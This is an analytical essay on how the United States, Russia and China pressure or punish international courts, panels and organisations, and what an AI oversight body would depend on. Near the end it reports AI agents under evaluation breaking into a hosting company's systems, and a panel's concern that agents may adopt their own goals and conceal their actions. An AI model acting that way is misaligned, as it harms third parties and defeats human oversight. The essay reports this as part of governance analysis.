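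By the end of 2017 Russia owed the Council of Europe €22.3 million, and the Council expected the debt to reach about €90 million by the end of 2019. *Budget and priorities of the Council of Europe for the biennium 2020-2021* (van de Ven, 2019) describes the secretary general's emergency plan, which would have cut €32.4 million, removed 250 people, almost a tenth of the staff, and frozen up to 30 per cent of the work that dues paid for. The plan spared the human rights court's ability to process cases, so other departments would have lost more. Van de Ven, the Assembly's budget rapporteur, wanted the Council to consider selling the Russian debt to a third party, but the secretary general dismissed the idea without studying it.

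Once Russia had gone two years without paying its dues, the Council of Europe's ministers could suspend it altogether, and Russian officials said they would leave if that happened. France and Germany negotiated a compromise. In May 2019 the ministers declared that every member was entitled to take part in the Assembly and obliged to pay its dues. In June the Assembly gave way and changed its rules so that a challenge to a delegation's credentials could no longer cause the delegates to lose their right to vote or speak (Glas, 2019, *Russia left, threatened and won*). It then readmitted the Russians by 116 votes to 62, although Russia still held Crimea.

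Russia paid that year's €33 million within a week but still owed €55 million for 2017 and 2018, according to Agence Europe (2019). It later paid this debt.

Glas concludes that Russia won and doubts that a country that contributed less would have been treated the same way. But Russia's threat to leave may have mattered more than the money. OSW's *Russia returns to the Council of Europe* (2019) reports that the main argument for keeping Russia in was its citizens' access to the human rights court, where about a fifth of pending complaints were against Russia.

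Events three years later support that view. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 15 March it gave notice that it was leaving the Council, which expelled it the next day. *Budgets and priorities of the Council of Europe for the period 2024-2027* (Schou, 2023) puts the resulting gap in that year's budget at €27.4 million. By 20 May all 46 remaining members had agreed to pay more, with Britain consenting at the last moment (Agence Europe, *Committee of Ministers of Foreign Affairs in Turin saves Council of Europe’s*). Replacing a 7 per cent share raises each remaining member's contribution by about 7.5 per cent, so they could have afforded to do the same in 2019.

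Members could afford to cover the loss, but it took the invasion to make 46 governments agree to do so. Before it, two members had blocked even a rise in line with inflation, and Turkey had just withdrawn its extra contributions.

### China and the Xinjiang report

China has relied more on persuading other governments than on formal powers. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said her office was finishing an assessment of Xinjiang, the region where China had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups. A spokesman said in December that the office would publish the assessment within weeks, but it took more than eight months to do so.

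During the wait, Chinese diplomats in Geneva asked other governments to sign a letter against publication. Bachelet said in August 2022 that about 40 states had signed such a letter, and that she was under "tremendous pressure" both to publish and not to publish. She released the report on 31 August, minutes before her term ended at midnight. Her office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

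It is hard to say how much of the delay the lobbying caused, because Bachelet had also visited China in May and given the government time to comment on the text. In a reply that her office published with the report, China said the assessment rested on lies from anti-China forces and interfered in the country's internal affairs. It described the detention centres as vocational schools that kept people away from terrorism. The Chinese ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, then said the office had closed the door to cooperation by publishing.

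The United States, Britain and several other countries asked the Human Rights Council to debate the report at its next session, without seeking condemnation or further inquiry. On 6 October 2022 the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. It was only the second time in the Council's 16 years that members had defeated a motion. Chen told other developing countries that they could be the next targets. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Senegal, all with Muslim majorities, voted with China. Some of them may have feared losing Chinese loans and trade, but many governments also object on principle to resolutions about single countries, so the vote alone doesn't show why they sided with China.

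### Refused access and a rejected award

An inspector who can't enter a country may never have enough evidence for a finding. In early 2021 an international team visited Wuhan to study the origins of COVID-19 with Chinese scientists, and some of its members complained that they had not received raw data on early patients. The joint report called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". On the day it was released, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, said that the possibility needed more investigation. In July he proposed a second study in China that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

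China rejected the plan for a second study. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said it showed "arrogance towards science". He argued that the first study had already dealt with the laboratory theory, that the next should look in other countries, and that patients' privacy limited what data China could hand over. Privacy is a real constraint, but scientists commonly handle it by removing names, and it does not explain why China refused laboratory audits. In June 2025 a new WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied the genetic sequences and laboratory records the group had requested. The group thought the evidence favoured a natural origin but could not rule out a leak.

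China did not punish the WHO for asking, but it did act against Australia, whose government had called for an international inquiry in April 2020. The next month China imposed duties of 80.5 per cent on Australian barley, officially as an anti-dumping measure.

In the South China Sea case, the tribunal ruled without China's cooperation. The Philippines brought the case in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to appear and paid nothing towards the costs, so the Philippines paid both shares. On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators in The Hague ruled that China had no legal basis for the historic rights it claimed over resources across most of the sea.

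China called the award "null and void". It said the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006. It also argued that the two countries had agreed to settle it by negotiation. The arbitrators had considered these objections at length and held that they could rule on the legal status of reefs and waters without deciding who owned any island.

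Chinese officials attacked the arbitrators' impartiality, but could do little else to them. The tribunal existed only for this case, so it had no budget China could block and no mandate that needed renewing. China instead concentrated on the Philippines, which had won the case. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become its president two weeks before the award, set the award aside and came home from Beijing that October with promises of $24 billion in loans and investment.

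### Human rights posts in the UN budget

The UN's budgets pass through the Fifth Committee of the General Assembly, where all 193 members usually decide by consensus, so any member can hold up an agreement until the others drop a post it dislikes. In June 2018, during talks on the peacekeeping budget, The New York Times reported that China and Russia were trying to cut human rights posts in peacekeeping missions. The staff in these posts record abuses by soldiers and militias, and their notes often become evidence for later findings.

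Both governments said such cuts would save money or remove duplicated work. China plausibly does want to save money, since it is one of the largest contributors to peacekeeping. But human rights staff cost little compared with troops and aircraft, so the choice of posts is better evidence of their motives than the sums involved.

Russia has more openly opposed investigators it considers illegitimate. In December 2019 it opposed using the UN's regular budget to fund the teams that collect evidence of crimes in Syria and Myanmar. It argued that the General Assembly had exceeded its powers by creating the Syrian team. It forced several votes and lost them all. China and Russia have probably achieved more in this committee by bargaining than by forcing votes, because a member that insists on a vote gives up the leverage that consensus provides.

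### How the three powers' methods compare

| Method | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld or late dues | UN, OPCW, WHO | Council of Europe, 2017–19 | UN, paid late |
| Financial sanctions | ICC judges, then the whole court | None in these cases | Two EU bodies, 2021 |
| Vetoes and blocked appointments | WTO appeal judges | Syria and North Korea investigators | None in these cases |
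| Votes against people, budgets or debates | Dismissal of José Bustani | OPCW attribution team | Debate on Xinjiang |
| Refused cooperation | Human Rights Council review | UN inquiry on Ukraine | Second COVID-19 study |
| Criminal law | Threatened against the ICC in 2018 | Nine ICC convictions | None in these cases |

The United States can apply financial pressure because banks everywhere need dollars and because it is the largest contributor to many international bodies. Russia pays only about 2 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and few judges in The Hague depend on access to roubles, so it has to use other powers, such as its veto, its courts and its intelligence services. China pays far more than Russia, but has mostly used its influence over other governments' votes and its control over who enters China.

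Russia and the United States have targeted some of the same people at the ICC, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The Insider's *Russia issues prison sentences in absentia against ICC judges* names the nine people convicted in Moscow. Four of them, Khan, Tomoko Akane, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza and Reine Alapini-Gansou, are also under US sanctions. A Russian conviction limits where a judge can travel, while US sanctions can stop her bank card from working at home. Russia put Khan on a wanted list in May 2023, but his reported trouble with email and British banks began only after the United States sanctioned him in February 2025.

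The contrast is only partial, however. Russia withheld its dues from the Council of Europe and won a change in the rules and the return of its delegates, which is more than the United States gained by not paying UNESCO for twelve years. The United States has also used votes and blocked appointments very effectively. In 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to obey an International Court of Justice judgment in favour of Nicaragua.

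Like Russia, the United States has used criminal law and spying against international bodies, by threatening prosecution and reportedly by tapping phone calls. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, threatened in 2018 to prosecute ICC judges in American courts. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had listened in on the phone calls of Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, while looking for reasons to remove him.

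China is an especially poor example of a vetoing power, since it abstained on the Syria and North Korea mandates while Russia cast the vetoes. In March 2021, after the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over Xinjiang, China sanctioned the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee and a committee of EU ambassadors. China was responding to sanctions rather than to a finding, and its measures did little damage because the targets did not depend on Chinese banks. Chinese sanctions might do more damage to a body that bought essential equipment from China.

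Different states can also use these methods against the same body. Russia failed to stop the OPCW's attribution team, but the United States, which had voted to create the team, did more than any other member to cause the OPCW's pause in December 2026.

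## Does retaliation change what international bodies find?

Retaliation can change what a body finds in four ways. The body may withdraw a finding, delay or soften it, or stand by it but avoid similar ones later. It may also lose the capacity to make findings because it no longer has enough judges, money or legal authority. Withdrawals and closures are usually public, but a prosecutor who quietly drops a line of inquiry leaves much less evidence. It is therefore easier to tell how often retaliation closes a body than how often it makes one more cautious.

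### What happened to the findings

| Body | Finding | Pressure or punishment | Fate of the finding | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | Prosecutor may investigate Americans over Afghanistan, 2020 | US sanctions on the prosecutor | Stands | American part set aside in 2021 |
| ICC | Warrant for Putin, 2023 | Russian convictions of nine officials | Stands | Warrants for four more senior Russians in 2024 |
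| ICC | Warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, 2024 | US sanctions on judges, then on the court | Stands | Further rulings against Israel |
| UN mechanism on Syria | Syrian government used sarin, 2017 | Russian vetoes | Stands | Closed in 2017 |
| UN panel on North Korea | Russian breaches of UN sanctions | Russian veto | Stands | Closed in 2024 |
| OPCW | Syrian forces used chemical weapons | Russian and Chinese votes against the team and budget | Stands | Five reports by January 2026 |
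| WTO Appellate Body | US anti-dumping methods broke trade rules | US block on appointments | Stands | Too few judges since December 2019 |
| UN human rights office | Possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, 2022 | Chinese lobbying | Published after months of delay | Repeated its concerns in 2024 |
| Council of Europe's assembly | Condemnation over Crimea, 2014 | Unpaid Russian dues | Stands, but the penalty was lifted | Supported Russia's removal in 2022 |
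| South China Sea tribunal | No legal basis for China's historic rights, 2016 | Chinese pressure on the Philippines | Stands | None, as it existed for one case |

No body in the table withdrew its finding. The Council of Europe's assembly came closest when it gave up the penalty it had imposed on Russia. Its members are politicians, who can bargain more freely than judges or inspectors.

The Syria mechanism, the North Korea panel and the Appellate Body all lost their capacity because each needed a renewed mandate or a new judge, which a single state could legally refuse. Sanctions and unpaid dues have hurt staff and slowed work but so far have not closed any body in the table. The table leaves out José Bustani's dismissal from the OPCW because there was no finding to withdraw.

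Other international bodies do withdraw findings. In June 2016 the UN put the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen on its annual list of forces that kill and maim children, then removed it within days. Ban Ki-moon, then the secretary-general, said publicly that he had to consider the risk that millions of other children would suffer if governments stopped funding UN programmes. Saudi Arabia denied making threats, and the UN put the coalition back on a list in 2017. Ban could change the list himself because it was part of his report, whereas a court would normally need a legal reason and a new hearing to reverse a ruling.

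### The ICC and American conduct in Afghanistan

The ICC's Afghanistan investigation is the best-known case in which a body may have avoided a finding. In 2017, Fatou Bensouda, then the prosecutor, asked for permission to investigate. According to Dawn's *ICC prosecutor defends dropping US from Afghan probe* (2021), she said there was reasonable suspicion of war crimes by the Taliban, by American forces and by the CIA in secret prisons abroad. In April 2019, a week after the United States cancelled her visa, a panel of judges refused her request. They thought an investigation had little chance of success, partly because governments were unlikely to cooperate.

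The appeals judges overruled that panel in March 2020. The Afghan government then asked the court to wait while it investigated the crimes itself, so the case was already on hold when the United States sanctioned Bensouda that September.

Karim Khan succeeded her in June 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul two months later. On 27 September he asked the judges to let him resume the investigation, since nobody could expect the Taliban to investigate themselves. He said he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and "deprioritise" everything else, including the alleged American crimes. He cited the court's "limited resources", according to Dawn. In December he told the court's members that, on the evidence, these two groups had committed the worst crimes in gravity and scale.

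The decision angered human rights groups. Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* warned that leaving out American and Afghan government forces would raise grave questions about the legitimacy of his office. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, objected that he had not informed or consulted victims beforehand. The National (2021) reported that Horia Mosadiq, an Afghan activist who had spent years helping victims to support the investigation, called the decision "an insult to thousands of other victims". The decision invited the suspicion that American pressure had worked.

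Khan's explanation has some merit. The Taliban and Islamic State had killed far more people, and his office had many other investigations to pay for. President Biden had lifted the sanctions in April, so Khan was not under direct threat when he decided. His later conduct doesn't suggest timidity either. In May 2024 he asked for warrants against Netanyahu and Gallant, although he knew what had happened to his predecessor.

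But the argument from resources is weakened by the long summary the US Senate published in 2014 of its own inquiry into CIA detention, which investigators could have used as a starting point. Gravity is a good reason to put the Taliban first, but a weaker one for setting aside allegations that the appeals judges had specifically allowed prosecutors to investigate. Khan could also have been sincere about resources and still have been influenced by American hostility, because a case against Americans would have needed more resources and achieved less if Washington obstructed it.

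The judges let the investigation resume in October 2022. According to ICTJ, a group that works on justice after conflict, the judges stressed that their permission covered "all alleged crimes". The legal finding therefore stood, but the work on Americans remained set aside. The court's first public warrants over Afghanistan, issued in July 2025, were for two Taliban leaders.

If the decision was a concession, it achieved little, because Washington later sanctioned both Khan and three of the judges who had allowed the investigation. American pressure plausibly contributed to Khan's choice, but nobody has shown that it did.

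### The tribunal that ruled against Zimbabwe

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc that now has 16 members, opened a tribunal in Namibia in 2005. Individuals could use it to sue their own governments. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) reconstructs what happened to the tribunal and two other courts from case records, press reports and more than 50 interviews.

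The tribunal's first major case came in 2007 from Michael Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer whose land President Robert Mugabe's government wanted to seize. Another 77 farmers joined him. After the judges ordered Zimbabwe to let Campbell stay on his land for the time being, Mugabe's supporters kidnapped him, beat him and burned the farm.

In November 2008 the judges ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to pay fair compensation. The government had argued that colonial history had put most of the best land in white hands, so any attempt to correct this would mainly affect white owners. One judge accepted that argument. The majority said that giving land to the poor and landless might have been legitimate, but most of it had gone to members of the ruling party.

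Mugabe ignored the ruling. In June 2009 the judges found Zimbabwe in contempt and reported the country to the summit, the regular meeting of SADC's leaders. In response, Mugabe's justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, argued in a 42-page memorandum that the tribunal had never legally existed because too few SADC members had ratified its protocol. SADC later hired an outside expert, who rejected this claim.

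By then Mugabe had a simpler method. He could block appointments, because SADC's leaders decide by consensus. In August 2010 the terms of five judges were about to end, and the leaders neither renewed them nor replaced a Zimbabwean judge whom Mugabe had withdrawn. That left four judges, too few to accept new cases. In May 2011 the leaders declared a moratorium on all cases, and by mid-2013 the contracts of the judges and staff had run out.

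Other governments could now revive the tribunal only on terms that Mugabe would accept. In August 2014 the leaders adopted a new protocol that let only states bring cases, so a farmer like Campbell could not have brought one.

The judges held their position despite the threat to the tribunal. They issued another contempt ruling in July 2010, a month before the summit that left the tribunal short of members. Although Zimbabwe destroyed the tribunal, the leaders never overturned the Campbell judgment, and Campbell's lawyers used it in the South African courts to make Zimbabwe pay about $20,000.

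Reviving the tribunal has proved very difficult. *SADC makes tentative move to revive suspended Tribunal* (Fabricius, 2025) reports that South African courts ruled that President Jacob Zuma had breached the constitution by helping to suspend the tribunal. In June 2026, a regional farmers' group wrote to justice ministers asking them to appoint judges and threatening legal action if they gave no date, according to CITE's *Regional farmers’ group calls for revival of SADC Tribunal* (2026). The ministers agreed to continue national consultations, according to The Herald's *SADC ministers adopt laws to boost regional integration*. The communiqué that SADC (2026) issued after its August summit does not mention the tribunal.

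### Why two other African courts survived

Governments in West and East Africa also tried to punish regional courts, with less success. In 2008 the court of the Economic Community of West African States found the Gambia responsible for torturing a detained journalist and ordered it to free him and pay him $100,000. The Gambia then proposed six changes to the court's powers. One would have made victims go through their national courts first, and in the Gambia the president controlled the judges.

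Officials in the West African secretariat told the judges and human rights lawyers about the plan in advance. Eleven campaign groups protested publicly, and lawyers filed an emergency suit. A committee of legal experts advised against the changes, justice ministers agreed with the committee a week later, and the Gambia gave up the plan.

Kenya did better against the East African Court of Justice, which in November 2006 stopped Kenya's nominees from taking their seats in a regional parliament. Within about a month, the member governments amended the court's treaty to add an appeals chamber, a two-month deadline for complaints and new grounds for removing judges. But Uganda and Tanzania would not abolish the court, and the judges upheld their order. Kenya held new elections for the seats in May 2007.

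The East African judges later took on human rights complaints, even though the treaty said they would need a further protocol to do so. They had clearly not been intimidated. Kenya's amendments still limited later findings, because governments used the new deadline to defeat several credible complaints.

Alter and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the secretariats, lawyers and campaigners. In southern Africa the secretariat denied judges travel money and gave tribunal officials only 48 hours' notice of the decisive 2011 meeting. Several interviewees said secretariat staff had helped Zimbabwe misreport what the leaders decided.

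This explanation is convincing for southern Africa, but three cases can't rule out other explanations. The Gambia was small and had little influence, and torture is harder to defend than land reform. The difference in the courts' rules probably mattered too. A judge on the West African court stays in office until a successor arrives, so Mugabe's tactic of letting terms expire would not have emptied that court.

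### The United States and the ILO, 1977 to 1980

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the best example for those who think that leaving works. The United States left in November 1977, listed the changes it wanted, and returned in February 1980, saying that many of them had happened.

The ILO sets labour standards and checks whether governments keep them. At its yearly conference, each country has two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each votes separately. In June 1974 the conference condemned Israel for racial discrimination and for violating trade union rights before any expert body had examined the charges (Beigbeder, 1979, *The United States’ Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*). A year later the conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and the American delegates walked out.

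In November 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the required two years' notice that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization (ILO). He complained that the ILO condemned countries without a fair procedure, applied human rights standards selectively, spent too much time on politics, and let governments control delegates who were supposed to be independent.

The complaint about procedure was fair, and the problem got worse during the notice period. In June 1977 a coalition of delegates, without punishing anybody, stopped the conference from adopting its own committee's critical report on countries that had broken labour standards, among them the Soviet Union and Chile. The vote was 137 in favour and none against, but 197 delegates abstained, so there was no quorum.

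Domestic politics also influenced the American decision to leave the International Labour Organization. George Meany, the head of the main trade union federation, wanted the country to leave, and President Carter needed political support for his energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties. Kissinger had signed the notice of withdrawal even though he personally opposed leaving.

The ILO lost a quarter of its income, or $42.3 million from a two-year budget of $169 million. It cut $36.6 million and asked its members for the remaining $5.7 million. Thirty donors gave about $1 million more than it asked for. The ILO abolished 110 posts, about 4 per cent of its staff, and closed a highly regarded series of legal publications.

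In June 1978 the conference considered another resolution against Israel, but this one failed for lack of a quorum. The resolution's sponsors had ignored an ILO expert group's finding that Arab workers' conditions had improved somewhat. Beigbeder thought the American exit had influenced the vote, although many members were also tired of political disputes. He saw no constitutional reform at the ILO and no effect on other UN agencies.

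Carter (1980), in *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, gave a more favorable account, saying that members had strengthened the independence of delegates, reinforced due process and begun to investigate violations in several countries, including the Soviet Union. He needed to justify rejoining, so his account deserves some caution. The truce on Israel was short. In June 1980, four months after the Americans returned, the conference adopted a resolution about Israeli settlements and Arab workers.

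The exit probably changed how delegates voted for a while. But it is poor evidence that leaving can change what experts conclude, because the United States was asking the conference to pay more attention to its experts, while a state that dislikes an inspector's report wants people to pay less attention to it.

### Exits, threats and survival

Political scientists have studied much more often whether organisations survive than whether they keep making unwelcome findings. *Exit from International Organizations*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, examines 198 states over more than a century and treats exit as a way to negotiate change. The working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that one departure seldom brings an organisation closer to its end, and that organisations often adapt to satisfy an unhappy member, sometimes while it is only threatening to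 leave.

The pattern is similar in regional organisations, which states have threatened to leave more than 120 times since 1945 and have left more than 50 times. *Between Crisis and Revival* finds that the changes made afterwards often strengthen the organisation. Threats to leave therefore seem to win reforms fairly often. But a reform, such as the lower share of the UN budget that the United States won in 2000, is different from a changed finding.

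Leaving also has drawbacks. *Exit from International Organizations* reports that investors see countries that leave as riskier and that these countries are less likely to win an elected seat on the Security Council, though the material harm is limited on average. The United States, Russia and China have permanent seats, so they don't need to win election to the Council.

Almost 40 per cent of the international organisations created since 1815 no longer exist, according to *Who gets to live forever?*, a CORDIS report on an EU-funded research project. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 using survival analysis, which estimates what makes an event more or less likely over time. Of the features it tested, only the size of the secretariat significantly predicted whether an organisation would close. Organisations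 with large staffs coped better with outside pressure.

Governments tend to give large staffs to organisations they value, so the size of a secretariat may partly measure political support. Parts of an organisation can also survive its closure. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that 21 had some legal or material continuity in a successor.

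A bigger problem with using this research to study findings is that counting whole organisations misses the closure of bodies within them. The Syria mechanism, the North Korea panel, the Appellate Body and the southern African tribunal all stopped work, but the UN, the WTO and SADC still exist. A large secretariat may help an organisation survive while governments shut down the small part of it that judges them.

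Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) argues in *After Exit* that an institution holds up after the United States withdraws its support only if other actors are willing and able to take the lead. This fits several of the cases here. The European Union organised a substitute for the WTO's appeals court, and the Council of Europe's remaining members covered Russia's share of the budget after 2022. In southern Africa the obvious leader was South Africa, but Zuma went along with the regional tribunal's suspension. But it is hard to tell who is able to lead until an institution has survived.

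*The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs’ Ability to Deal with Challenges* (Sommerer, Verhaegen and Dijkstra, 2026) uses a conjoint experiment to try to separate the effects of particular rules. Experts compare descriptions of organisations whose features vary at random, so the experiment can isolate the effect of one feature at a time, which is rarely possible with historical cases. But it measures what experts believe would help, and they may be wrong about how a great power would behave.

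### Findings that nobody made

Self-censorship is the effect this research is least likely to detect. Suppose ten bodies each have enough evidence for a finding against a great power. Three keep quiet because they fear punishment. The other seven publish, and stand by their findings even after the great power punishes them. An outsider who sees only those seven concludes that retaliation does not work, although fear of it prevented three of the ten findings.

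The opposite error is also possible. If a great power mostly threatens bodies it expects to give way, its threats will often succeed and will look more effective than they would be against a stubborn court. Russia may have pressed the Council of Europe partly because it knew France and Germany wanted Russia to stay. Only a dozen or so cases are well documented, and three concern the same court, so it is hard to tell which error is larger.

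Researchers could learn more by comparing early drafts with published reports, or by checking whether a body treats similar conduct by strong and weak states the same way. But drafts usually stay confidential, and an official who gives in to pressure has little reason to write down why. Ban Ki-moon was unusual in explaining his decision within days.

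## What would a body that judged a major AI power depend on?

No international body can yet find the United States or China in breach of an agreement on AI. Existing institutions study the technology, test it or promote common standards. Researchers have designed bodies that could judge a state. All of them need the cooperation of the countries and companies they would report on.

### The institutions of late 2026

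The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits them to summarising existing research in a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report and in shorter briefs. It excludes military AI and gives them no right to inspect a data centre or demand a company's records.

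The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief in September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributes the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The brief is uncomfortable for an American company, but it is not an adverse finding, because the panel has no rules to apply.

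The panel has no budget of its own. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", at a time when the UN is cutting staff. Governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions if they do so publicly. The General Assembly may decide the panel's future during the session that opens in September 2027. No state has a veto there, so none could end the panel the way Russia ended the Syria and North Korea investigations, but a majority could still vote to end it.

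Governments have little control over what the UN's AI panel writes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN talks on AI, contrasts it with the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summaries. Developing countries wanted a loose link between governments and the AI panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Oweke warns that policymakers may ignore scientists who are completely isolated from governments.

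National AI safety and security institutes have more technical skill. Britain opened the first in 2023, and the United States, Japan and others followed. Their staff test advanced models, mostly with the companies' consent, and compare methods through an international network. Each institute works for its own government and has no authority over another state.

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France convened governments and companies to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. More governments soon joined, including Britain and Japan. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc,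 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and national authorities oversee the safety standards. A company could therefore turn an evaluator away by arguing that the test was not appropriate, and no international body would have the power to overrule it.

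UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants something stronger, and at a summit in Barbados on 23 November he asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The proposed contents, listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". The list does not specify whether the overseers would judge states as well as models. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

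### Designs for a body that could judge a state

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. States would agree on minimum safety standards, which national regulators would apply to companies. The organisation would check whether each country's rules and regulators were good enough. If a country failed, the others would ban imports of goods that relied on its AI, and could also stop selling it specialised chips.

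States are often reluctant to punish one another, so the scheme could make enforcing these bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with a violator would then risk losing its own certificate.

The proposal recommends that the board include technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without advanced AI industries, and that its procedures stop anyone from using the organisation for unrelated political ends. The recommendations do not cover the budget or how the head is appointed and removed.

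National regulators would deal with the companies, so the organisation would hold few commercial secrets, and a leading AI country could accept it more easily. But the organisation would rely on American regulators for much of its evidence about American companies. A finding against the United States would also oblige other members to stop buying AI products that their own businesses use every day, and some would probably refuse. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a project by moving it into the military.

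The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban some research. Members would track AI chips and let inspectors verify how data centres use them. If a country broke the rules, members could take protective measures, including force as a last resort. Such a body could hardly work without the two countries it was most likely to judge, however it chose its head and raised its money.

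In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a third model, an authority for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's members pay dues, and its 35-member board appoints the director general with the approval of the full membership. When the board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can report the country to the Security Council. If an AI body copied this arrangement, the United States or China could veto any Council penalty against itself.

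### The American position

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution in August 2025 without a vote. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

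The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (Associated Press, *UN approves science panel on AI impact*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI.

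The worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because it objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. But no country may have more than two members, and the United States has as many as China. A panel that can only summarise research also seems unlikely to take authority over AI from anyone. The American objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow, and it would apply much more strongly to a body that could find states in breach.

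Washington remains open to some discussion. Lovelace said it would work with "like-minded nations", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris talks. At home, it prefers that companies regulate themselves. In September 2026 President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

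The administration has also punished Europeans for trying to regulate American technology companies. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five people. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The other four led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to make American platforms censor opinions they opposed. Earlier that month the EU had fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the act.

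The complaint about Breton had some basis. In August 2024 he published a letter warning Musk about the act just before Musk interviewed Trump on X, and the European Commission distanced itself from the letter. But he had resigned more than a year before the fine. The timing suggests the bans were a response to the fine, while the official reason is broader, so they fit the mixed-motives grade. Although the bans were about online speech and had little to do with AI safety, they are the nearest precedent for how Washington might treat the staff of an AI body. A similar ban would prevent an inspector from visiting American data centres.

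### The Chinese position

China voted for the UN panel, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia. China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building (helping poorer countries to develop and use AI) a "core issue". When the Assembly created the panel, the group of developing countries that negotiates alongside China stressed "sovereignty, equity and transparency", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its seat.

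China has an interest in shared rules because American export controls restrict its access to the best chips, and it would like a say in who may buy them. Supporting the UN also wins it goodwill from countries that feel excluded. But China has given up very little for this support so far, because neither the panel nor the UN's yearly dialogue on AI requires a government to admit inspectors. China could also use its emphasis on sovereignty to argue against a body that sought inspections.

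China refused the WHO's proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan and rejected the South China Sea award, but it has accepted OPCW inspections of its chemical industry since the late 1990s, under rules that apply to every member. It might accept inspections of data centres on similar terms, particularly if the United States did too. Its vote for the panel is weak evidence of how it would react to an adverse finding.

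### What the body would need, and from whom

| Need | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Dues | Member governments, especially the largest payers |
| Bank accounts and dollar payments | Commercial banks, and the US Treasury, which can penalise them for serving a client |
| Cloud computing and office software | Mostly American companies, with Chinese ones as the main alternative |
| Chips for its own tests | American designers, Taiwanese manufacturers and the US officials who license exports |
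| Access to models and data centres | AI companies, and the governments that can order them to grant or refuse it |
| Visas | The host state and every state the body inspects |
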